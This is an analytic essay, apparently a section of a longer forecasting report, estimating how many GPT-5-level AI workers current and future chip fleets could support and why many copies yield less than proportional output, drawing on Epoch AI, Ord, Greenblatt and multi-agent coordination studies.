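The number is very uncertain. If matching the brain takes 10¹³ FLOP per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the same chips could run 12 million brains. At the high end, 10¹⁷, they could run 1,200. Carlsmith put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at less than 10%. If it does, all of OpenAI's inference chips together would fall well short of one brain.

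For work that models already do, tokens per task is the best of these measures, because it counts the tokens a model actually used on a job that somebody had timed. The brain figure is more useful for a future system that can do everything a person can. Such a system might need far more computation per word than GPT-5 does, and the brain is the only working example.

### Newer figures

AI companies' fleets have grown quickly. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, from September 2026, of the chips that the largest developers had in use, in H100-equivalents:

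| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 |

About half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and training. That leaves around 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025, 1.8 times the number used in the October estimate. If nothing else changes, the estimate rises from 7 million workers to 13 million. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple during 2026, which would raise the total to about 40 million by the end of the year. These figures assume that each worker performs as well as GPT-5 and uses as much compute. OpenAI's newer models may be larger, and a model with twice as many active parameters would halve the count.

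The estimate also depends on whose chips are counted. Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than seven times what OpenAI was using. A company whose model could do any desk job could earn more per rented chip than almost anyone else, so it would presumably keep renting until it had a large share of the world's supply. A government that wanted to keep such a model secret might instead confine it to a few guarded data centres.

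Epoch AI's throughput estimate for Nvidia's newest chips is a good starting point for a worldwide estimate. It is based on running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6 scores about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so it seems fair to use GPT-5's figure of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day.

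The number of workers depends heavily on how much text each request contains. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for coding agents, the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second, or the work of 65 to 650 million people. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce 500 million output tokens a second, or the work of 5 to 54 million people. These chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time, so the world's total capacity was higher.

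Actual use was much lower than the chips could support on typical coding requests. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. If there are 25 input tokens for every output token, output is about 17 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 2 to 21 million workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blogger's estimate based partly on the industry's revenue, gives 6.8 million for early 2026. It assumes a digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 2.9 million per working day, which is well inside the range for GPT-5.

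Figures from two technology companies suggest that all these counts may be too high. Epoch AI calculates that Meta's employees were each using about 1 million output tokens a day, and that some engineers at Apple could spend up to $300 a day, enough for around 5 million tokens from a leading model. By the task-token measure, each of them already had the help of roughly one digital worker, but few managers would say such an engineer had gained a full-time colleague. Some of the tokens presumably go on failed attempts and on work nobody would have paid a person to do.

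A more recent estimate is based on memory, because a long-running agent has to keep what it has read in memory the chip can access. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, an index of the group's work, lists an October 2026 report by Jason Li, who estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. With efficient open models, the number would be in the billions. A headline in Epoch AI's newsletter said the buildout could support more AI agents than the US has workers. For frontier models, that is true only at the very top of the range, though agents running day and night could work three times as many hours as the same number of people.

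### How fast the count grows

The number of workers at a fixed standard grows because companies spend more on chips, because each dollar buys more computing, and because better algorithms get the same result from less of it. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in spending at about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, the improvement in hardware at 1.5-fold, and the gain from algorithms at a conservative 3-fold. The product is

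$$2.5 \times 1.5 \times 3 \approx 11,$$

or roughly tenfold a year. Spending and hardware alone imply that computing power grows 3.75-fold. The five developers in the table did slightly better in 2025, going from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in total to 6.1 million.

Even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of work by at least a factor of four each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

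Prices have fallen faster than that. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In another, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman for Epoch AI, it fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, from 2023 onwards. Price is the right measure for a customer deciding whether to hire a person or use a model. It is a less reliable guide to the number of copies, because competition can push prices down even if each copy needs as many chips as before.

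The growth in the number of workers is the fall in price multiplied by the growth in spending. Multiplying by the growth in computing power instead would count improvements in hardware twice, because the fall in price already includes them. If the price falls 13-fold a year and spending grows 2.5-fold, the number of workers grows 33-fold a year, which is probably an upper limit.

At tenfold annual growth, OpenAI's 7 million AI workers of October 2025 would become 700 million by October 2027 and 7 billion a year later, about twice the number of people employed worldwide. But they would still only be as capable as GPT-5. Newer models may be larger or use more inference on each task, and Genewein and colleagues warn that this could cancel much of the gain if most valuable work needs the newest models. Li estimates that billions of agents could run on efficient models, but at most 171 million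 on the strongest ones.

These figures give a rough estimate of how scarce copies would be when a system that can do any desk job arrives. Suppose it arrives at the end of 2026, at a company with OpenAI's chips, and needs 100 times as much compute per working day as GPT-5. The company could run about 400,000 workers, and if that number grew tenfold a year, it would have a billion in three and a half years. If the system needs 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-5, the company starts with 4,000 workers and takes nearly five and a half years to reach a billion. Starting with only 1,000 copies is therefore possible, but only if the system needs even more compute than that.

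### What the number leaves out

These counts cover only work that the AI can already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in October 2025, because almost every job includes tasks that GPT-5 could not do. Suppose it could do 30% of the tasks in a typical office job. Seven million digital workers could then take over that 30% in about 23 million jobs, but the people in those jobs would still have to do the other 70%. The count also assumes that copies can work together without losing productivity, which matters little for separate tasks but a great deal for a large shared project.

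AI is usually much cheaper than a person on the tasks it can do. Epoch AI estimates that an hour's worth of debugging costs $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. This gap gives employers a strong reason to reorganise jobs around the tasks AI can do. AI can also do some things no person could, so once it covers most tasks, the number of human-equivalent workers is better read as a lower bound on its effect.

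How much 7 million workers matter depends on where they work. Spread across the world economy, they would add about 0.2% to the workforce. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have only around 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers. If AI could do those employees' work, the 7 million would outnumber them by 700 to one.

The number of AI workers that the chips can support can fall as AI improves. When a model first manages a harder kind of task, it often uses a great many tokens for each hour of human work it replaces. Including those tasks raises the average number of tokens used per worker, so the same chips support fewer workers, although the AI can do more than before. A forecaster who tracks the number of workers therefore also needs to track the automated task share, the fraction of tasks that AI can do without people.

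## Better work or more copies

A company with a fixed stock of chips can finish more jobs if it uses less computing on each. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, have widened this choice, because the same model can now use anywhere from a few hundred to several million tokens on a question. Estimates of how many AI workers the chips can support are usually based on a fixed number of tokens per task, but operators choose that number. A system usually crosses an individual-level threshold soonest when it uses many tokens per task, which limits how many tasks the company can finish.

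### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose an operator has 10,000 units of inference compute. The model succeeds on 10% of tasks when it uses one unit on each, and on 30% when it uses 100 units. Cheap attempts give 10,000 tries and 1,000 successes, while expensive attempts give 100 tries and 30 successes. With a budget $B$, a cost per attempt $c$ and a chance of success $p(c)$,

$$\text{expected successes} = B \times \frac{p(c)}{c}.$$

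Using 100 times the compute per attempt only triples the success rate, so each success takes 333 units on average instead of 10. But on a harder task where every attempt using less than 100 units fails, making more of these smaller attempts doesn't help.

The result changes again if only 100 tasks are worth doing. One one-unit attempt at each produces 10 successes and leaves 9,900 units for retries. If every attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance, 100 attempts at the same task all fail only about three times in 100,000, so retries solve nearly everything. But if the model can always do ten of the tasks with one unit and never the other 90, retries add nothing, and the larger attempts solve 30 tasks while the one-unit attempts solve 10. Real tasks are somewhere in between. Retries also help only if someone can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is true of a computer-checked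 proof but not of a business plan.

Operators can mix the two approaches. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that they can use 1,000 times the normal compute on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else. Extra inference helps most when a problem would take people a long time or require methodical reasoning, and when its solution can be checked objectively.

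A single benchmark score doesn't show the choice between better work and more copies. In July 2026, METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon", which plots a model's performance against money spent, on problems that people have already worked hard to optimise. A forecaster can use the curve to find the best result a model can achieve and the spending level that gives the most for the money.

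Businesses have recently moved towards cheaper models. According to figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp (Fortune, 2026), frontier models' share of American businesses' usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Longer-run data show the opposite trend. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of inference at a given quality falls 71% a year, but the average price buyers pay falls only 17%. Buyers must therefore have taken most of the improvement as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

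### Fewer, smarter copies at first

Inference per task matters most when a new level of ability first appears. The chips that trained a model can then run copies of it, millions of them by Amodei's estimate. Ord considers a developer that reaches the new level by using 100 times more inference per task instead of training a better model. The same chips can then handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The developer could also keep the same number of copies and run each 100 times slower. Amodei's copies, which work at 10 to 100 times human speed, would then work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

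The exact percentage depends on the comparison. A system that reaches the same level through more pre-training, the main stage of training, is usually a larger model and needs more compute per token. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training, so using 100 times the inference matches about 25 times the pre-training. By the standard recipe, a training run 25 times larger produces a model with five times the parameters, which needs five times the compute per token. With the same number of chips, a developer who relied on inference can therefore run 5% as many copies as one who relied on training. But a developer who completes the larger training run in the same number of days needs 25 times the chips. The developer who relied on inference could then run only 0.2% as many copies. Ord's 1% is between these two figures.

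In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay, Ord (2025) estimates that a tenfold increase in inference is worth a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training, but notes that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

Running costs rise too. If the first human-level systems are much cheaper than people, their owner can run them at a profit and use the money to rent more chips and run more copies, but this loop doesn't start if the systems cost more than people. Ord thinks such a high cost could be useful, because researchers could study the systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they transformed anything. AI would then have visibly crossed an individual-level threshold while still being some way from a civilization-level one.

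Ryan Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, put rough numbers on the same idea. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples each year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years. Greenblatt supposed that the first AIs to match top human experts would cost ten times as much as an expert paid $300 an hour, and would work four hours for every hour a person works:

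$$\frac{\$15\ \text{million}}{\$300 \times 10} \times 4 = 20{,}000\ \text{experts.}$$

Earlier estimates for the same moment were in the tens or hundreds of millions. The spending forecast has held up fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour. Greenblatt's tripling would put OpenAI at about $5 million an hour for that year. The assumption that the AIs cost ten times as much as people is a guess. At equal cost, the same chips would support 200,000 experts. Even 20,000 could matter a great deal for AI research while hardly affecting the wider economy.

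Greenblatt didn't expect the shortage to last. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini a year and a half after GPT-4, and it was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper, an improvement of about 20-fold a year. If expert-level AIs sped up AI research and the rate rose to 50-fold, 20,000 experts would become a million within a year. In a reply to a comment, Greenblatt suggested that the shortage might last three months or less.

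When expert-level AI work becomes cheap, an operator can still spend heavily on a few tasks to get better-than-expert work. Scarce superhuman labour can therefore exist alongside abundant expert-level labour. For example, a company might have a million AI engineers for ordinary work and the equivalent of a few hundred copies of a much better one for its hardest problems. Greenblatt warns that this could bring additional risks, which would not show up in a count of expert-equivalents.

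An operator might also have good reason not to use a system's newest level of ability at all. If cheaper attempts produce more value per dollar, as in the example with 1,000 successes against 30, most of the chips should keep doing the older kind of work. A laboratory could therefore announce that its system matches the best human experts and then rarely use it for work at that level.

### Does the cost come down?

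*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by Ord, also argues that the cost of the best AI work is rising. It uses a METR chart of how long a task each model can complete at different levels of spending. Ord defines a model's "hourly" cost as the cost of completing a task divided by the time the task takes a person. A human software engineer on the chart costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

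The models cost far more per hour near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that rising spending explains part of METR's trend, and that practical use will fall increasingly behind the trend.

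The dollar figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord notes that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older model, o1, so their true costs may be several times lower. The chart's costs are also limits on spending per task. A limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model completes, so dividing it by the model's typical horizon can give an hourly cost far above the usual one.

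A higher cost per task can also mean that the tasks are longer. Greenblatt therefore distinguishes a rise in the total cost of a task from a rise in its cost *as a share of what a person would charge*. Only the second makes human-equivalent workers scarcer. Suppose one model does one-hour tasks for $5 each and its successor does ten-hour tasks for $50. Both cost about 4% of an engineer's wage for the same work, so the same chips replace as many engineers as before. If the successor instead needed $50 to do a one-hour task more reliably, the share would rise to 42%, and the same chips would replace a tenth as many engineers.

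Reinforcement learning gives Ord another reason to expect high costs. In this later stage of training, a model practises on problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever worked. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that developers need 10,000 times more of this training to get the same gain as from 100 times more inference. Much of the training's benefit comes from letting models use longer chains of reasoning well. In one example from Ord's *The Scaling Series*, the chains became about 30 times longer, and the extra length improved performance more than the training did at a fixed length. Customers would pay for those extra tokens every time they used the model, whereas a developer pays for training once.

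Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) that inference may not stay expensive. It agreed that new abilities often need a lot of inference, but estimated that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Its best example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold a year. Developers can lower costs by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips with better software.

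Epoch AI also questioned the figure of 10,000, because Ord had read slopes off charts with few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because better training methods can change such slopes a lot. In one study of smaller training runs, a newer algorithm's slope was more than twice that of an older one. Epoch AI had doubts about its own trend too, since very small models may never have strong general abilities, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work.

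Ord and Epoch AI are mostly measuring different things. Ord's costs are for the newest models at the limit of their ability, and Epoch AI's are for a fixed level of ability, so the first can keep rising while the second falls quickly. Most forecasting thresholds are fixed, so Epoch AI's measure is the right one for them, and expensive inference delays reaching them but does not permanently prevent it. Ord's concern matters more where only the best available system is useful, such as in a race between laboratories, because each new level of ability starts out expensive.

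### Training in place of inference

Developers can often use more computing in training so that the finished model needs less, or the reverse. Epoch AI lists several ways of keeping performance the same while moving compute between the two:

| Technique | How it works | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Train a smaller model for longer than the cheapest training recipe suggests | More | Less |
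| Distillation | Train a small model on a stronger model's outputs | More | Less |
| Tree search | Explore possible decisions while the model runs | Less | More |
| Repeated sampling | Generate many answers and keep the best | Less | More |
| Chain of thought | Work through a problem in written steps | Less | More |

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combined search with distillation. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search that called the network thousands of times chose better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, which improved the network, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the program with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. As Ord notes, the network without any search reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The computation used for search during training had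 produced a skilled network that needed very little computation to play.

If this works as well for language models, the first copies of a much better system might not be scarce, because Ord's 1% figure applies only when the extra inference is used for customers' tasks. It is much less clear that language models can improve as much as AlphaGo Zero did, since few jobs have rules as exact as Go's, and Ord lists several ways the process might stall.

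Which kind of compute to buy also depends on how much use the model will get. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $d$ the number of questions that users ask and $I$ the number of tokens in each answer. Leaving out constants and the later stages of training, Ord approximates a model's lifetime compute as

$$C \approx ND + dNI.$$

If a model is trained on 10¹³ tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, users have to ask 10 billion questions before running it takes as much compute as training it. The model could write trillions of tokens to answer a single question without adding much to the total compute.

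Now suppose users ask a trillion questions, so that running the model takes 100 times as much compute as training it. Making every answer ten times longer multiplies total compute by about ten. Using ten times more compute for training multiplies the total by only about three, because the model has about three times the parameters and each answer takes about three times the compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, the extra training also brings a larger improvement. Extra training is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to sell an ability to the whole world, while extra inference is better for one who wants to show once that AI can do something.

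Epoch AI argues that because better training improves every copy, AI has *increasing returns to scale*, meaning that doubling the input more than doubles the output.

Let $f(T, I)$ be the output from training compute $T$ and total inference compute $I$. (Here $I$ covers all the copies, not one answer.) Epoch AI makes two assumptions:

- For a given model, twice the inference compute produces twice the output, so $f(T, I) = g(T) \times I$ for some function $g$.
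- Dividing training compute by $x$ and multiplying inference compute by $x^c$ leaves output the same, so $f(T, I) = f(T/x,\ I x^c)$.

Setting $x = T$ in the second assumption gives $f(T, I) = f(1,\ I T^c)$. By the first assumption, this equals $g(1) \times I T^c$, so

$$\text{output} \propto I \times T^c.$$

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that $c$ is about 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. Its numerical example uses that value:

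| Model | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Model B has twice as many copies as A, and model C has the same inference compute as A but uses it twice as well. Model D has both advantages, so it produces four times A's output from twice the inference compute. In general, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by $2^{1+c}$, which is 2.8 if $c$ is 0.5 and 5.4 if $c$ is about 1.4, the value implied by Ord's rule of thumb.

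The trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, but Epoch AI shows that output still grows faster than compute as long as the ratio of training to inference stays within a range where the trade-off works. Models A and D both divide their compute equally between the two. The returns must run out at some point, when more training no longer helps with a given task. Epoch AI also sets aside the fall in prices that a large increase in AI output would cause, and assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, which is doubtful because the copies would have to coordinate.

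The formula also implies that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one, which seems wrong for difficult work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the research that each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

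In this model, research needs many kinds of task, and more of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, then even unlimited copies can multiply the research of a fixed human staff by no more than

$$(1 - \alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily one kind of task substitutes for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. Capability has a limit of its own when compute is scarce. If the chips supply only as much labour as the human staff, then AI that can do every task no more than doubles the total.

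### From possible to affordable

The time between a system's arrival and its widespread use depends partly on how quickly its cost falls. Suppose a system costs $R$ times as much as the expert it matches, and its cost falls by a factor of $k$ each year. It costs the same as the expert when $k^t = R$, so the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln k}.$$

If the system starts out 1,000 times as expensive as the expert, it will match the expert's cost in three years if its cost falls tenfold a year, or in about five years if it falls fourfold a year.

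Published trends span a wider range. The 71% annual fall in the price of inference of a given quality is about 3.4-fold, while Epoch AI estimates a 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI. Hardware alone would lower prices much more slowly, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait if 10 times dearer | Wait if 1,000 times dearer |
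|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 3.4-fold | 1.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.49-fold (chips only) | 5.8 years | 17 years |

The chips-only row shows how much the short waits depend on continued progress in software. The starting cost is harder to predict than the rate of decline, but if the cost falls tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the starting cost changes the date by only one year.

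AI systems can also match an expert's cost before they are abundant. With Greenblatt's budget of $15 million an hour, a company could run 50 copies of a system that costs $300,000 an hour. If the cost fell tenfold each year, after three years each copy would cost $300 an hour and the same budget would pay for 50,000. If copies worked four times as many hours as people, they would be equivalent to 200,000 experts. If the company also tripled its spending every year, that number would be 5.4 million. Even then, the world economy would need many such companies, or several more years, before its growth rate changed much.

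The real wait could be shorter or longer than the formula gives. Some buyers would pay far more than an expert's wage for work that no expert could finish in time, such as designing a vaccine early in a pandemic. AI that speeds up AI research could also make costs fall faster than they have so far. But heavy demand could push up the price of chips, and experts could lower their rates to compete. A forecast that AI will match human experts in 2030 should therefore state what the AI's work will cost. If it costs 1,000 times an expert's wage in 2030 and costs fall 4- to 10-fold a year, AI would become competitive between 2033 and 2035.

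## Why a thousand copies do not do a thousand times the work

A thousand copies of an AI can do close to a thousand times the work of one copy when the jobs are separate, such as answering different customers' emails. They do less than that when they work on the same thing, such as a large program or a new drug, because some steps have to wait for others and the copies have to keep each other informed. They may also do the same work twice or all make the same mistake. Counts of AI workers usually don't adjust for these losses.

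### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If $n$ workers can share a fraction $f$ of a job evenly, and one worker has to do the rest in order, the group finishes faster than a single worker by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be divided among more workers. Ten workers finish in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. A thousand workers take about 5.1 hours, or 19.6 times as fast. The five hours that can't be divided limit the gain to 20-fold, however many workers are added.

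The speedup depends heavily on $f$. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job that is 80% divisible, which four processors can speed up 2.5-fold and unlimited processors only fivefold. For a thousand workers to speed up a job 500-fold, about 99.9% of it must be divisible. Few people could say whether a research project is 95% or 99.9% divisible, so the law is better for showing that a limit exists than for predicting where it is. Lin and colleagues also adapt the law to AI agents, but they describe their version as a rough heuristic, not a validated scaling law.

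Making the copies faster shortens the five hours of work that cannot be divided, which adding more copies does not. If each copy works at ten times human speed, those five hours shrink to half an hour, and a thousand copies finish the job 196 times as fast as one person. This works only if the five hours are spent thinking, because neither faster copies nor more of them would shorten a wait for cells to grow.

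### Keeping each other informed

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is *Brooks's law*. New people need training, which takes up the time of those already there, and every extra person adds to the communication. In a group of $n$ people where everyone talks to everyone, there are

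$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

channels between pairs. Ten people have 45 channels, and a thousand people have 499,500.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, turned this into a cost model for teams of AI agents. Suppose each channel takes a fraction $c$ of the time of the agent at either end. In a fully connected group, each agent has $n - 1$ channels, so the group does as much work as

$$n\,[1 - c(n-1)]$$

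agents with no one to talk to. If $c$ is 1%, a group of ten does the work of about nine. Output peaks at around 50 members, who do the work of about 25. A group of 100 does the work of one, because everybody spends 99% of the day in conversation.

A reporting tree, in which each agent has one manager, needs only $n - 1$ channels. Each channel takes up the time of two agents, so the average agent spends a fraction $2c(n-1)/n$ of its time on channels. If each channel again takes 1% of an agent's time, this fraction is about 2% for 1,000 agents, which leaves the equivalent of 980 agents working full-time.

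Managers spend more time than average on communication. One manager with 999 reports would need ten times as many hours as there are in the day to communicate with them all. If no manager has more than ten reports, each spends at most 11% of its time on communication, but the organisation needs four levels. A message between workers in different branches may have to go up three levels and down three, and each step takes time and may lose some detail.

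Zarov and colleagues also measured how much time coordination took in teams where a "CEO" agent could hire specialists running on the same weights. It took 12% of working time when the CEO could hire at most one specialist and 30% when it could hire up to eight. The formula for a tree fitted these figures much better than the one for a fully connected group. But the fitted value of $c$ was about 16%, not 1%. At that rate, a tree of 1,000 agents would do the work of about 680.

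That number is unreliable because it extrapolates from nine agents to a thousand. The fitted model can't be correct even for nine, since it implies that a CEO with eight direct reports would spend 130% of its time talking to them. In the larger teams, specialists spent at most about 3% of their time dealing with the CEO and about 12% dealing with each other, so the formula matches the total coordination time but not how that time was divided. The total also depends on what counts as coordination. If reading and writing shared documents doesn't count, the share of time the average agent spends coordinating falls from 21% to about 13%.

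Some coordination is useful, because agents that never communicate will duplicate work and miss each other's errors. During training, teams that hardly coordinated scored below average, and so did teams that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating.

### Doing the same work twice

When two laboratories race to solve the same problem, the one that finishes second usually adds much less than the first. Growth economists call this "stepping on toes", and they represent it with an exponent, λ, the *parallelization exponent*:

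$$\text{effective workers} = n^{\lambda}.$$

When λ is 1, a workforce of 1,000 counts as 1,000 workers. It counts as 126 when λ is 0.7 and as 32 when λ is 0.5. Doubling the workforce raises its effective size by 62% when λ is 0.7 and by 41% when λ is 0.5. Increasing the effective workforce tenfold takes 27 times as many workers when λ is 0.7 and 100 times as many when λ is 0.5.

Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula has no ceiling. A million workers count as 1,000 if λ is 0.5 and as almost 16,000 if it is 0.7, whereas Amdahl's law limits them to a 20-fold gain on a job that is 95% divisible. The results differ because Amdahl's law describes a single job, while λ usually describes a whole field, where extra workers can start new projects when the old ones are full. A forecast for very large numbers of copies can therefore depend more on the choice of formula than on the numbers put into it.

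Economists normally infer λ from how much research output rose when the number of researchers rose. Such an estimate includes losses from duplicated work, time spent on communication, and any fall in average talent as a field recruits more widely. A forecaster who uses it and then subtracts more for coordination is probably counting some losses twice.

It is unclear whether λ should be higher or lower for AI copies than for people. The thousandth copy is as able as the first, which is rarely true of the thousandth person hired, so a value estimated from human researchers may be too low. But two copies that have read the same files are likely to try the same idea first, which would lower λ. Experiments with teams of agents give some early evidence. The value of λ matters most in forecasts where AI speeds up AI research.

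### Making the same mistake

Copies can also vote on an answer or check each other's work. If many people guess at something and their errors are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel out. When the errors are correlated, much less cancels. If every pair of guesses has an error correlation of $r$, then $n$ guesses carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. This can never exceed $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.2, ten guesses count as 3.6 and a thousand count as almost five. With a correlation of 0.9, ten guesses count as about 1.1, and so do a thousand.

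*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether many runs of a cheap model could replace one run of a better one. Models compared pairs of technology projects raising money on Kickstarter and predicted which would raise more. In one test with 26 projects, four cheaper models each compared every pair ten times, and the researchers combined the results into rankings. The best of these had a correlation of 0.55 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A single run of GPT-5, set to reason at length, reached 0.69.

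Pooling raised three models' scores slightly and lowered the fourth's from 0.46 to 0.30, so the average change was about zero. The formula predicts this if runs of one model are highly correlated, though Csaszar and colleagues use a correlation of 0.9 only as an illustration and did not measure it. The test also covered only 26 projects. On a similar set of 30, a gap of 0.29 between the best model and the best human was only borderline significant, so a gap of 0.14 in this test could be partly luck.

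Using models from different companies helps only a little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, consulting all three is equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. Some of that correlation would exist even among good forecasters, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. People's forecasts are also noisier, which lowers the correlation between them and leaves more error for pooling to remove.

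Exam questions with known answers avoid that problem, but the results are not much better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. Letting the models look up the statutes would presumably have helped more than adding votes.

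Variety can still be worth paying for. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, on 113 questions. The best mix used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 cost the most, even though it was only third best on its own, because its forecasts differed more from the rest. (The search allowed at most three forecasts per model, so it never tried taking all five from one.)

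A thousand copies of one model might all misread the tax code in the same way, and a copy assigned to check the returns would probably approve them, whereas human accountants who misread it will mostly do so in different ways, and a colleague may notice. Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

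### Where copies have the advantage

AI copies also have some advantages over human staff in working together. Mainly, they can start with the same memory, communicate quickly and share what they learn, and they have no careers to protect.

People who join a project spend weeks learning what their colleagues already know. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy an AI system together with its memory, so a new copy can start with everything the original has read and worked out. This removes the training delay in Brooks's law. But sharing the same memory also makes the copies more likely to duplicate each other's work and repeat each other's errors, unless the operator gives them different instructions or information. Once they start on different tasks, their memories diverge and they have to communicate as human colleagues do.

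AI copies can read each other's work much faster than people can. Zarov and colleagues assume that an agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, based on the speeds of their own servers, so it can read 300 tokens in the time it takes to write one. Suppose each of 1,000 copies reads everything the others write. For every token a copy writes, it has to read 999, which takes as long as writing 3.3 more. The copies therefore spend 77% of their time reading, and together they write as much as 231 copies working alone. Adding more copies raises this number towards a limit of 300. People read perhaps five times as fast as they type, so the same limit for a human group is about five. The calculation leaves out the time needed to think about the text and the limit on how much text a model can process at once.

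Fast reading is more useful for letting a manager supervise more workers than for letting everyone read everything, which few organisations would want. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, so an AI organisation could need fewer levels of management than a human one. Having fewer levels would reduce delays and loss of detail, but it would not make a job more divisible.

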